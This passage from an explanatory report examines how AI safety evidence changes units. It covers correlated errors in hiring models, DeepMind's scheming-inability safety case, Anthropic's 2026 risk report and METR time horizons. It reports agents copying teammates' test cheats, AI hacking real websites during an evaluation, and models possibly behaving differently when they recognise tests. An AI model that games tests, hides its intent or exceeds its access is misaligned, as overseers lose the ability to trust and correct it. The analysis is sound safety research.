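The results also differ between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. That is reassuring about this model on these tasks, but Vaid notes that another 2026 study found Claude Opus 4.7 copying teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and in most experiments the first cheat was planted, so the results can't be used to predict how often an operator's own team will start cheating. They are still strong evidence that a low cheating rate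 in single agents does not guarantee a low rate in teams.

### When several operators fail the same person

Different operators' AI systems can fail on the same cases even if the systems never communicate. Suppose three employers each use AI to screen job applicants, and each wrongly rejects 5% of qualified people. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three reject a given qualified applicant is 0.05³, or 0.0125%. If the employers use the same model in the same way and make identical errors, the chance is 5%.

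If a million qualified people apply to all three employers, 125 are rejected everywhere in the first case and 50,000 in the second. Both cases have 150,000 wrongful rejections in total, so an audit of each employer's error rate would find no difference between the two cases.

Even if only a tenth of each employer's errors come from a cause that affects all three, the chance that all three reject an applicant is about 0.51%, or 41 times what it would be if their errors were independent. A faulty model update could be such a cause, since it can reach every operator on the same day.

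Hiring provides the best real data. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used one vendor, pymetrics, which used older machine-learning methods, not language models, to score applicants' performance on computer games. Among people who applied to four positions, the vendor's algorithms recommended rejecting 10% from all four. Among those who applied to ten, they recommended rejecting 4% from all ten.

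Both rates were higher than independent decisions would produce. The algorithms rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so four independent rejections would occur about 3% of the time (0.418⁴). The researchers used a more careful baseline, based on the rejection rate at each position. The 4% figure for ten applications represents about 21 of only 522 applicants, while the figure for four applications covers more than 35,000.

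Some of this excess comes from differences in applicants' qualifications, which would lead even employers with unrelated methods to reject many of the same people. Bommasani and colleagues compare their data with an earlier study of 108 large US companies, in which rejections looked independent. But that study used fictitious applicants with résumés designed to be about equally appealing, which removed most of the differences in quality that would lead separate employers to agree. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the agreement at pymetrics was shared error.

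In the same data, the vendor as a whole looked fairer than some of its algorithms were. US guidelines treat a hiring process as suspect if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the rate for the group selected most often. Across all positions, the algorithms recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, which passes that test. But the guidelines apply to each job separately, and 10.6% of the jobs failed the test for Black applicants. Those jobs received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications.

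### How often language models make the same mistakes

Using different models reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. The overlap was greater between models from the same company, and between more accurate models from different companies.

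We can't use that 60% in the calculation for the three employers. It covers only questions that both models got wrong, but the calculation requires the chance that a second model is wrong given that the first one is. For a yes-or-no decision, two models that are both wrong always agree, so the 60% wouldn't help us estimate that chance.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If each firm had ranked applicants independently at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. If every firm had used the same ranking, it would have been 75%. Using a variety of models therefore excluded far fewer people than a single shared ranking would have, but far more than independent rankings would have. All the firms had the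 same job description, which makes agreement more likely than in a real market.

As with pymetrics, some of that agreement may be correct. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, separated part of the error from it. They had ten language models choose between pairs of invented candidates, then changed only the name or graduation date on one profile to suggest a different race, sex or age. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time.

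The models excluded 5.6% of candidates before they were trained to follow instructions and 17.3% afterwards. If each model had chosen between candidates at random, independently of the others, the figure would have been about 1%. Most of the increase came from greater agreement on things other than race, sex and age, and the trained models' choices also tracked qualifications more closely. But the trained models excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones with the same skills and job titles. Qualifications can't explain that gap, so it is good evidence of a shared bias. These results come from ten models given the same instructions, and ten real employers would probably differ more.

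Researchers disagree about how much harm a shared algorithm does. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that when many firms adopt the same algorithm, everyone can end up worse off, even if it is the best one available to each firm. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that sharing an algorithm raises the risk of exclusion. They argue that an ensemble, which combines several algorithms into one, can do at least as well as using them separately.

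The employer example shows why it matters how an ensemble is built. Suppose the three employers have independent models with 5% error rates, and all switch to the majority vote of those models. The vote is wrong 0.725% of the time, so total wrongful rejections among the million people fall from 150,000 to 21,750. But the employers now make identical decisions, so the number of people wrongly rejected by all three rises from 125 to 7,250. A regulator trying to minimize errors would prefer the vote, but one trying to prevent people from being shut out of work might not. An ensemble that used a different model for each employer would restore the original figures.

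Shared errors can also fade or persist depending on the market. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) studied AI agents in a freight market where prices, capacities and ratings responded to their choices. The agents agreed strongly on the first day, but whether they kept agreeing depended on the market's rules, not on the mix of models. The hiring experiments measured only one round of decisions, so they may be a poor guide to exclusion over several years.

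The same arithmetic applies inside a single product when one model checks another. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer 1% of the time and a filter misses 10% of harmful answers in general. If the errors are independent, 0.1% of answers are harmful and get through. If the filter uses a similar model and misses half of this chatbot's harmful answers, 0.5% get through. Kim and colleagues found this kind of overlap when they used models to grade other models. The graders marked wrong answers as correct if they would have made the same mistake. An operator should therefore measure the filter's miss rate on harmful answers from its own chatbot.

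## Checking a safety case for changes of unit

Even with good test results for a model, a filter and a finished product, a developer may still need to show that using the product is safe enough. A safety case sets out that argument in writing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to Britain's nuclear industry, which formally adopted it in 1965. AI researchers have taken a serious interest in it since 2024. Because the steps are written down, a reader can check which unit each one refers to.

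### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. Evidence, such as a set of test results, establishes facts people can trust. An argument is the rule that connects evidence to a claim, or sub-claims to a larger claim. The "particular object" is the unit of the claim, and the bridging assumption belongs in the argument.

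Suppose a bank claims that its customer-service assistant won't reveal one customer's data to another. It offers two sub-claims: the model refuses requests for other people's data, and the database shows the assistant only the records of the customer who has logged in. The evidence for the first is that the model refused all of 2,000 test prompts. The unit can change in three places:

- In the top claim, "the assistant" could mean the model, the product, or the product as customers use it on every channel the bank offers.
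- Between the sub-claims and the top claim, the unit changes from parts to a whole. Both sub-claims could be true and the assistant could still leak data from a shared inbox that neither of them mentions.
- Between the test result and the first sub-claim, the unit changes from 2,000 prompts to all the requests that customers might make.

Older industries had less trouble with the top claim. As Lee, Zhu and colleagues explain, engineers build an aircraft control system to a precise specification, so the safety argument mostly holds until someone changes the design. But the owner of an AI product often depends on a model that another company may update without notice. The object named in the claim can therefore change after the owner has approved the case.

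### The case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro. They claimed that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on the case and reported their findings in April 2026 (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*).

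Write H for the ability to cause severe harm covertly, S for stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans, and A for situational awareness, meaning the model's grasp of what it is and what situation it is in. DeepMind's argument then has two premises and a conclusion:

If H, then both S and A.

Not S, or not A.

Therefore, not H.

The argument is valid, and lacking either ability is enough for its conclusion, as long as S and A mean the same thing in both premises. In the first premise, they are abilities in a real deployment. The support for the second comes from proxy tasks, which are tests that stand in for a real deployment. If "not S" means only that the model did badly on those tasks, the conclusion doesn't follow.

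Barrett and colleagues graded the evidence for both versions. They judged that the test results moderately supported narrow claims, such as the claim that the model does not reliably show top-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the ability in deployment. They gave the same grades for situational awareness.

A hypothetical example shows how much a change of unit can weaken a test result. Suppose a system that lacks a dangerous ability fails a test for it 95% of the time. If the test closely matches deployment, a system that has the ability might fail only 5% of the time, so a system without it is 19 times as likely to fail. If the test leaves out the tools and memory that the system will have in deployment, a system that would be dangerous with them might fail half the time, and the ratio drops to 1.9. If having and lacking the ability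 seemed equally likely before the test, a failure makes it 95% likely that the system lacks the ability when the test is realistic, but only 66% likely when the test leaves out the tools and memory.

The reviewers graded in words and published no such ratios, because the numbers would have been too subjective. They also noted that the stealth tests overlapped, so the number of tests overstated the evidence.

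### What the top claim left open

The review's most useful findings are about scope. Three parts of the claim could each be read narrowly or broadly, and Barrett and colleagues could not tell from the published paper which reading DeepMind meant.

| Part of the claim | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| The "AI model" | The language model alone | The model with its scaffolding, long-term memory, tools and guardrails |
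| "Internal deployment" | Use by a few teams | Use across Google, which has about 185,000 employees |
| The source of harm | The model's own covert aims | Also honest mistakes, or people misusing the model |

The size of the deployment matters because expected failures grow with use. If a model did something dangerous in one task per million and each employee gave it 1,000 tasks a year, deploying it to 200 researchers would produce an average of 0.2 dangerous events a year, and deploying it to 185,000 employees would produce 185. A test large enough for the research team could therefore be far too small for the company.

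The case also did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to define it themselves, as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Counting by incident is a choice of unit, and it leaves out harm that builds up through thousands of small events.

A safety case can also change units over time, by applying a result from one tested model to later, untested ones. According to the published summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro's tests, if a model stays below DeepMind's alert thresholds, the company assumes that models developed before the next regular round of testing will stay below the danger level too. The thresholds may leave enough margin for this, but the reviewers pointed out that developers are improving some of the underlying abilities because those abilities make products more useful. The reviewers wanted the safety case to state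 what observation would invalidate it.

The "top human-level" standard is based on a comparison between the model and Google's employees. Barrett and colleagues found no worked examples or data to support the comparison and described it as an intuitive analogy. The comparison also changes units, because an employee is one person, while a model can run as many copies at once that tend to make the same mistakes.

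### How far the criticism goes

Barrett and colleagues also praised the evaluations as thoughtful, commended DeepMind for releasing them openly, and found the paper unusually explicit about its structure and some of its weak points. They could find many of the problems they criticized only because DeepMind had published its argument.

They also judged the paper by the standard for a real deployment decision, without knowing whether DeepMind had used it for one. If it was exploratory research, the missing details about Google's workforce matter much less, but the gap between proxy tasks and ability in deployment still matters, because it affects the conclusion as written.

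The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind beyond a clarification of the top claim before they started and comments on a draft near the end. DeepMind may have had a precise description of the system that it did not publish, so "unclear" describes the paper and not necessarily what the company knew. The reviewers also set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, so a long list of faults was likely. Their findings weaken the argument for safety but do not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

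### Following one line of a 2026 risk report

The same check works on longer documents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models up to July 15. One section assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which roughly means a model acting against its developers' intentions. Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

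*Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic's definition of misalignment as "a latent property of a specific computation". Anthropic then defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from all misaligned computations, after safeguards. Misalignment is therefore defined for a single computation, but the one-word risk rating applies to everything the covered models do, inside Anthropic and for its customers.

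That change of unit is sound, because expected harms add up even when the failures are connected. Mowshowitz accepts the sum but doubts its usefulness, since nobody knows the expected harm of one computation. Anthropic instead divides the risk into three kinds of misalignment: known, unknown and pervasive (present across a broad range of inputs), and unknown and context-dependent (present only in narrow circumstances). For each kind:

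Risk = chance that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

A catch rate counted in incidents can be used as the last term in this formula only if the incidents are about equally harmful. Suppose safeguards stop 99 incidents that would each have done one unit of harm, and miss one that does 901 units. They have stopped 99% of the incidents but only 9.9% of the harm.

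One line of evidence supports the rating through Claim 3, "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", which is supported in turn by Claim 3.1, based on Anthropic's experience with earlier models. The unit changes from an earlier model in the evidence to a covered model in the claim, mainly Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model called Model 2. The argument therefore needs two bridging assumptions: that Anthropic would have noticed such misalignment in the earlier models, and that the new models resemble them in whatever causes it.

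Even if both hold, the sample is small, because a claim about the next model rests on the number of models Anthropic has examined rather than the huge number of conversations it has seen. Suppose it had examined 20 earlier models and found no severe pervasive misalignment in any. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, that record would be compatible with such misalignment in up to about 14% of models. It would also be weaker evidence than 20 independent tests, because a developer's successive models have a lot in common.

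Whether the new models resemble the old ones depends on the measure. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead on a capability index, which he reads as about a month of progress. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". It also lists as one limitation of its argument that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

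Some evidence also weighs against the assumption that Anthropic would have noticed. Mowshowitz points to an evaluation in which AI had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, including three incidents of hacking real websites. Anthropic found out only through a later large-scale review. Failing to notice incidents is different from failing to notice that a whole model is misaligned, but it still weakens the assumption.

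Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four sub-claims. It words Claim 3.1, which is based on past models, as "unlikely". The other three are based on experiments with deliberately adversarial training ("somewhat unlikely"), on how Anthropic trained the covered models ("somewhat unlikely"), and on its alignment assessment ("unlikely"). Four modest findings can together support "very unlikely", but only if they would not all be wrong for the same reason, as the employers who shared a hiring model could be. One possible shared cause of error is that models may behave differently when they recognize a test, which Anthropic acknowledges may happen more than it believes.

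According to Mowshowitz, the claims together would have supported "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain. Anthropic later attributed that uncertainty to incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. The adjustment is sensible, but a reader can't tell how much of it, if any, accounts for the step from earlier models to new ones.

### Safeguards and reviews have units too

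A company can also describe a safeguard as part of a product when the safeguard runs in only some deployments. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew attention to a disclosure in the August report that the filters had not run on conversations with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. A test showing that the filters work well would not have applied to those conversations. The gap does not show that any contractor got dangerous help, and contractors are a much smaller group than the public.

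A conclusion can be right even when the evidence offered for it describes the wrong unit. Anthropic's report of February 2026 rated the risk from AI automating research as very low, based partly on a staff survey about how people used the model. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) found that the answers provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. But METR agreed with the rating because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

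In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both can be true because a company can reach a warning level before catastrophe becomes likely.

An outside review needs the same scrutiny as the safety case itself. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Such a review can find errors in an argument, but it can't confirm that the models behave as the report describes.

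### Evidence from the whole life of a system

Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers tend to test a finished system, find no serious problem and conclude that it is safe to deploy. They would start the safety case much earlier. Aircraft makers test engines against bird strikes, but most of the safety case for an aircraft rests on design decisions made to reduce known dangers. An AI safety case built this way would begin with a list of hazards and an acceptable level of risk, then record what the developer did about each hazard during design, training, testing and use, until the system is retired.

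They also want an argument between every claim and its evidence. In one published template, the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, so nobody has written down why results on particular hacking tests should hold for the system as a whole. Writing out that argument would expose the kind of gap that Barrett and colleagues found in the DeepMind case.

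Evidence from the whole life of a system brings in new units. Evidence of careful training is about a process, and evidence of a good safety culture is about a company, but a careful company can still produce a dangerous model. Feakins and colleagues' proposal also depends on methods from reactors and aircraft working for AI, whose abilities developers often discover only after training. They accept that the reason for borrowing safety cases disappears if none of these methods carries over.

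The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is for collecting evidence about risks throughout development. They agree that a badly made safety case can become "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision already made.

### Questions for a reviewer

Barrett and colleagues say that with closer contact they could have rejected the DeepMind case early and asked for the missing information before spending more time on it. A reviewer should therefore settle the top claim before examining the tests.

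1. What decision does the case support, and what exactly must be true for that decision to be right?
2. Is the top claim about a model, a product or a deployment? Which version, tools, memory, permissions and users does it cover?
3. Which harms count, how large must they be, and does the case count them per incident or in total?
4. When does the claim expire, and does it extend to models that nobody has tested yet?
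5. If the sub-claims are about parts, what shows that the parts are safe together?
6. Does each important word, such as "ability", mean the same thing in the test result as in the conclusion?
7. If the claim were false, how likely would the same test result be?
8. How many separate units does the evidence contain? A million conversations with one model are still evidence about one model.
9. What single mistake could make several lines of evidence look reassuring at once?
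10. Is each safeguard switched on in every deployment that the claim covers, and who checked?
11. Did the outside reviewers test the system, or did they only read about it?

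## Checking a forecast that goes from tasks to jobs, companies and the economy

Many of the best-known claims about AI are forecasts based on how well it does on test tasks. A typical argument is that AI can now do tasks that take a skilled person days, so it will soon do most office jobs, companies will need far fewer people, and the economy will change within a few years. The unit of analysis changes three times in that argument, and each change needs its own bridging assumption.

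| Step | Bridging assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Task to job | The job consists of tasks like those in the test, and people can hand them over. | An accountant also has to find out what the client forgot to mention. |
| Job to company | The company can turn the time saved into more output or lower costs. | Finished drafts wait for the one manager who can approve them. |
| Company to economy | The companies that gain are typical and aren't just taking business from rivals. | Two advertising agencies both work faster and compete for the same clients. |

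### How METR measures time horizons

Forecasters cite the time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025, more often than any other task score. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long skilled humans take, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method's four main steps.

1. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt each task. METR averages the times of those who succeed, using a geometric mean, and relies on estimates for some tasks.
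2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. Analysts fit a curve to the results: ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × ln(h / t). Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and h and β are the numbers that make the curve fit best.
4. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%, so h is the time horizon.

The horizon therefore measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI can work alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

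*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

The trend is more reliable than any one model's horizon. METR (2026) reported in January that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. If all those times were too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would be the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by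 a factor of 2.3 either way. Whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals remains untested. If it did, the error would grow with task length and could change the doubling time too.

Equal steps on METR's chart also don't represent equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

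### What "half the time" refers to

METR says a 50% success rate means something between an even chance on every task of that length and always completing half of them while never completing the others. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

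A manager with one 27-hour task to assign therefore can't assume that the AI has a 50% chance of completing it. The chance may be close to 100%, or close to zero, in which case trying again won't help.

Even a true 50% chance of success is useful only if someone can check the result quickly. Suppose a task takes a person 27 hours, a reviewer needs 3 hours to tell whether the AI has succeeded, and a person does the whole task from scratch if it has not. The expected human time is 3 + 0.5 × 27 = 16.5 hours, a saving of 39%. If checking takes 13.5 hours, the AI saves no time.

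Some tasks are also worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, according to a note published by METR (2026) and written by a main contributor to the original time-horizon paper. Suppose a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, or 5.4 hours instead of 27. Extending the same curve to 98% gives about 18 minutes. This figure illustrates how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required reliability rises, but it is an extrapolation, because the curve has too few parameters to fit its upper end separately. According to the note, measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks for each range of task lengths. The research group Epoch AI also cites reliability when discussing why people still do many short tasks that seem within AI's reach.

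### From a 27-hour task to a 27-hour job

METR itself gives three reasons why even an 8-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs.

- The people it times are new to the task, like freelancers or recent hires. An employee who knows the project could finish the same work sooner, so 8 hours of METR's tasks may be much less than 8 hours of that employee's work.
- The tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR applied the same method to tasks that involve looking at a screen and clicking, horizons in 2025 were 40 to 100 times shorter.
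- The tasks have clear instructions and software can score them. Most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to score, and agents did worse when METR judged their work as a whole.

The November update included some work that needs more judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results are relevant to AI research, where someone has to decide which experiment is worth running.

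To measure the gap between test tasks and real work, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had published for AI use inside their own companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios can't be used to adjust METR's 27 hours, because that figure is a direct measurement at 50% success and Naam's comparison uses extrapolations at 80%. The gap is still strong evidence against using horizons on test tasks as forecasts for a company's own projects. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to a bigger leap, made in many social media posts, from the chart to the prediction that AI will replace a large share of office workers.

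The opposite mistake is to assume that an AI needs a 40-hour horizon to do a 40-hour week of work. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Many people spend their working week mostly on short tasks, so a model with a horizon of a few hours might be able to do a large part of their jobs.

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

When AI speeds up some parts of a project and not others, the slow parts limit the total gain. Suppose AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before. Then:

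Overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − f) + f / s]

If AI makes 60% of a 100-hour project go ten times as fast, that part takes 6 hours instead of 60. The other 40 hours remain, so the project takes 46 hours, an overall speed-up of about 2.2 times. Even if AI did its 60% instantly, the speed-up would be only 2.5 times.

The share f must be calculated from the hours worked before the speed-up. Afterwards, the faster part takes 6 of the 46 hours, or 13%. An analyst who surveyed staff at that point and put 13% into the formula would get a speed-up of about 1.1.

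The formula assumes that people do the steps one after another and in the same proportions as before, but both can change. If checking the AI's work adds 20 hours to the slow part, the speed-up falls from 2.2 to 1.5. But a team may also shift its effort to the kind of work that now takes less time, such as by running more experiments and holding fewer planning meetings. The discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa of METR covers the strictest case, in which programmers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and each piece of code still needs as much of that other work as before. The team can then at most double the code it produces, however fast coding becomes.

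The formula also can't be used to work out, from the overall speedup alone, what share of a project got faster and by how much. A project could go twice as fast because half of it became instant, because 56% became ten times as fast, or because 75% became three times as fast.

### What became "about twice as fast" at Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published the results of an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that METR compared how quickly Anthropic's models improve on well-specified tasks now with how quickly they improved between March 2024 and October 2025. Much of the coverage repeated the phrase "twice as fast", but the figure applies only to one company's rate of progress on one kind of task. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

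The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR says this number may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

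The finding does not mean that Anthropic's researchers work twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that AI must be speeding them up by much more. The argument has three steps.

1. Progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more computing power for training. If each used to contribute half and the growth of computing power hasn't changed, then algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
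2. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. In a simple model, research output is proportional to √(labour × computing power). With the same computing power, doubling output takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times.
3. Easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough estimate for today is ten times.

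The answer depends heavily on the square root in step 2, which is an exponent of 0.5 on labour. With an exponent of 0.7, tripling output would take about 5 times the labour, and with 0.3 it would take about 39 times. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to the estimate. But in its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR cited its own research showing that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

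The argument also depends on AI having caused the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. The blogger nostalgebraist suggests another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length before answering, and AI agents weren't yet good enough to explain that. Anthropic's progress may have doubled in speed in late 2025 because the same training method paid off later there. On this account, the whole industry seems to have accelerated twice only because the lead passed from one company to the other.

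METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but that doesn't rule out a better training method as the cause. METR's reasons for crediting AI are mostly not public. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Readers also can't apply the bottleneck formula to Anthropic, because the public version doesn't give speed-ups for the separate stages of training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws the more limited conclusion that if extra labour from AI has already doubled the pace, a shortage of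 computing power for experiments can't be as tight a limit as some economists thought, though it could still become one later.

Another change of unit, from well-specified tasks to overall progress, arises with Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for a doubling of "overall capabilities progress". Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. That conclusion assumes that progress on well-specified tasks represents progress overall, but METR calls the link to broader real-world ability uncertain. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration across the industry was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can easily check answers, and warned that other tasks may not have sped up as much. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold, but it based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it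 expects to build, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

### A test on whole freelance projects

The projects in the Remote Labor Index are closer to jobs than METR's tasks are. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, video and game design. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. The freelancers had spent a mean of about 29 hours on each project and a median of 11.5 hours.

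In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported success rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

If a 27-hour horizon applied to all kinds of work, the best models should complete well over half of these projects, since most took less than 27 hours. The best score is lower, probably because many of the projects involve visual design or sound and because the judges look at the whole product. But the score rose sixteenfold in 13 months, so we can no longer safely assume that progress on messy, real-world work will be slow.

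Completing a project is only part of a freelancer's job. The client has already decided what to ask for and put it in writing, and the AI doesn't have to answer questions, revise its work after a phone call or find the next client. The 41.3% is also a share of projects. The share of freelancers' hours or income that AI could replace may differ, because a few large projects could account for much of both.

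### Why the adoption figures don't conflict

Surveys of AI use in 2026 produced figures that seem hard to reconcile.

| Figure | Unit | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 25% use AI | US businesses | Census Bureau |
| 53% use AI at work at least a few times a year | US employees | Gallup |
| 16% use AI at work daily | US employees | Gallup |
| 37% report any effect of AI on operating profit | Companies in a survey | McKinsey |

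The Census figure appeared in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, 2026), Gallup's in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) and McKinsey's in *The state of AI in 2026*. The share of employees who use AI is higher than the share of businesses that do because the Census figure gives a business with four employees the same weight as one with 40,000.

Suppose a town has 100 businesses. Seventy-five have 4 employees each and don't use AI, while 25 have 68 employees each and do. Then 1,700 of the town's 2,000 employees work at a business that uses AI. If 1,060 of those 1,700 use it at least a few times a year and 320 use it daily, the town matches the first three rows of the table exactly. Employees can also use a chatbot on their own at a company that wouldn't describe itself as using AI.

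McKinsey's 37% is the share of companies answering its survey that saw an effect on profit from AI, so it can be higher than the 25% of all businesses that use AI. The survey is international, and in past years many of the respondents worked for large companies. In the invented town, if 9 of the 25 businesses that use AI saw an effect on profit, that would be 36% of the users and 9% of all businesses.

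These figures don't measure how much work AI does. If the 16% of employees who use AI daily used it for one hour of an eight-hour day, and other employees' use was negligible, AI would be used in 2% of working hours. A forecaster could cite the 53% to argue that AI has transformed work, or the 2% to argue that it has barely begun to. Use also varies by industry, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI.

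### Adding up task savings across the economy

Economists have a standard way to go from tasks to the whole economy. If AI lowers the cost of some tasks, the gain in productivity is roughly the share of the economy's costs that those tasks account for, multiplied by the percentage saved on them. The economist Daron Acemoglu used this rule in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) to forecast the effect over ten years. The calculation used four numbers:

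- AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic value.
- Using AI would be profitable within ten years for 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks.
- AI would cut labour costs on those tasks by 27%.
- Labour makes up roughly 53% of the cost of such tasks.

Multiplying them (0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.53) yields a gain of about 0.66% over the whole decade. Acemoglu thought even this was too high, because the experiments behind the 27% covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

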